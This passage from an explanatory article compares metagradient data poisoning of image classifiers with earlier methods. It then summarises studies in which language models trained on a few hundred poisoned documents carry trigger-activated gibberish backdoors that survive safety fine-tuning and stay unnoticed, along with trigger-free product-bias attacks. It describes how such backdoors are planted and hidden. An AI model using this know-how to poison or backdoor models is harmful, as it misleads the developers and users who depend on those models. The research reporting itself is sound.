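An attacker also can't make the victim use a smooth training routine, so the researchers trained a standard version of the network on data containing the finished poison. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 14 under the smooth routine. In the main test, they also trained each model from new random parameters on reshuffled data, so the damage doesn't depend on the particular run that the attacker differentiated through.

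### What changed since back-gradient optimisation

The 2017 attack and this one both apply the chain rule to training steps, but they differ in three ways.

| | Back-gradient optimisation (2017) | Metagradients (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Cut short, at 60 to 200 steps for the small models | Complete, about 1,900 steps |
| Earlier parameters | Approximate reversal of each step | Exact replay from saved states |
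| Poison moved per gradient | One point | All 1,000 points |

The figure of 1,900 steps is based on the 12 epochs given in the main text of *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. The appendix lists 18 epochs, which would give about 2,900 steps.

Using a complete training run removes the bias towards poison that harms only the first few steps, and replay removes the error introduced by reversing steps. Maclaurin and colleagues' exact reversal method would also remove that error, but Engstrom and colleagues don't use this method because it rules out simple gradient descent and causes numerical precision problems.

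Moving all the points together saves the most computation, because one metagradient gives the slopes for about three million pixel values. For 1,900 steps with $k = 10$, each update still takes a little over four training runs plus the backward pass, and the updates have to run one after another. Engstrom and colleagues give no running time for the whole attack.

They don't test which of these changes made the attack stronger, and the training routine was also smoother. Joint updates alone are probably not enough, since MetaPoison, a targeted attack that also updates all its points together, did little damage to a ResNet-18 in the 2022 comparison.

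### How far this revises the view that networks resist poison

Researchers believed that deep networks resist small amounts of poison because earlier attacks had failed or done modest damage. The new attack, which uses valid pixel values, lowers accuracy by more than five points for each per cent of poison, while TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by less than two. This is good evidence that much of the apparent resistance came from weak searches for effective poison, at least for a small network on CIFAR-10.

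The poisoned model still classified 78% of the images correctly, and the attacker knew the training images and nearly the whole training procedure, so the result does not show that a small share of poison makes networks useless in general. Engstrom and colleagues tested one dataset, one poisoning fraction and two versions of one small network, without any filter for suspicious images. The poisoned images only had to be valid, so a victim who inspects the data might recognise them. In earlier experiments, larger training sets were harder to poison at the same fraction, and Engstrom and colleagues did not test whether this is also true of the new attack.

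The paper also reports metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but the researchers used them to choose useful training data, not to make poison. For the two-billion-parameter language model, they computed how its final performance would change if each example gained a little weight at a single step, 150 steps before the end of fine-tuning. That gradient has to pass through only the last 150 steps, whereas poisoned images appear in every epoch and affect the run from its beginning. The language-model experiment is therefore little evidence of how much computation it would take to poison a model of that size through a complete run.

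### Language models and denial of service

Two groups have trained large language models from scratch on poisoned text, and both describe one of their attacks as denial of service. In both cases the model prints gibberish only when the prompt contains a trigger, so these are backdoor attacks.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The poison imitated conversations in which a user's message contains a trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless, as developers do before release. The backdoor survived fine-tuning even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. When 0.1% were poisoned, up to 100% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger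 were gibberish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured poison by the number of documents rather than as a share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. They did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training.

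These numbers are thousands of times smaller than the fractions in the experiments on image classifiers, but the experiments on language models don't show that anyone can ruin a model with a few hundred web pages. Without the trigger, the poisoned models of Zhang and colleagues produced gibberish no more often than clean models did. Souly and colleagues made normal behaviour without the trigger part of the attacker's goal, because a backdoor is useful only while nobody notices it. When they installed a different backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model, its scores on standard tests of general ability stayed about the same.

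The gradient inequality from the section on single predictions plausibly explains why indiscriminate attacks are harder than backdoor attacks. Clean data directly counteract an indiscriminate attack, and every additional clean document counteracts it further. Clean data may hardly counteract a backdoor, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. The model can learn what to do after the trigger without getting worse at anything it learns from clean text.

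The toy average from the first section has no such separate case. If 0.00016% of its data are poison with a value of 10, the average moves by only 0.000016, and a fixed number of poisoned examples moves it even less as clean data are added. The experiments on image classifiers suggest the same, because even a fixed *share* of poison did less harm as the training set grew.

Souly and colleagues mention another reason for the constant number, that larger models learn from fewer examples. They also found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. Neither group isolates the effect of each factor.

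One attack by Zhang and colleagues works without a trigger. By poisoning 0.1% of the training data, they biased models towards one product over another, or towards false claims such as California being larger than Texas. The attack affects every user who asks about a poisoned comparison, but only on those comparisons, so it is closer to targeted poisoning. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses "denial of service" in yet another sense, for an attack in which a single poisoned fine-tuning example makes answers run on to the maximum length.

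None of this is evidence that language models would withstand an attack on their general accuracy, since the denial-of-service attacks were designed to leave that accuracy intact. The attacks also did not use bilevel optimisation. The attackers already knew what the model should learn from the poison, so they could write it from a template and random characters, which takes hardly any computation.

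An indiscriminate attacker would have to calculate which text does the most harm. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using metagradients to alter text so that nobody can train on it without permission, but they don't test this. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the attacker would need a way to turn the gradient into a choice between words. If the poison is spread through all of pre-training, each update to the poison would take as much computation as several pre-training runs.
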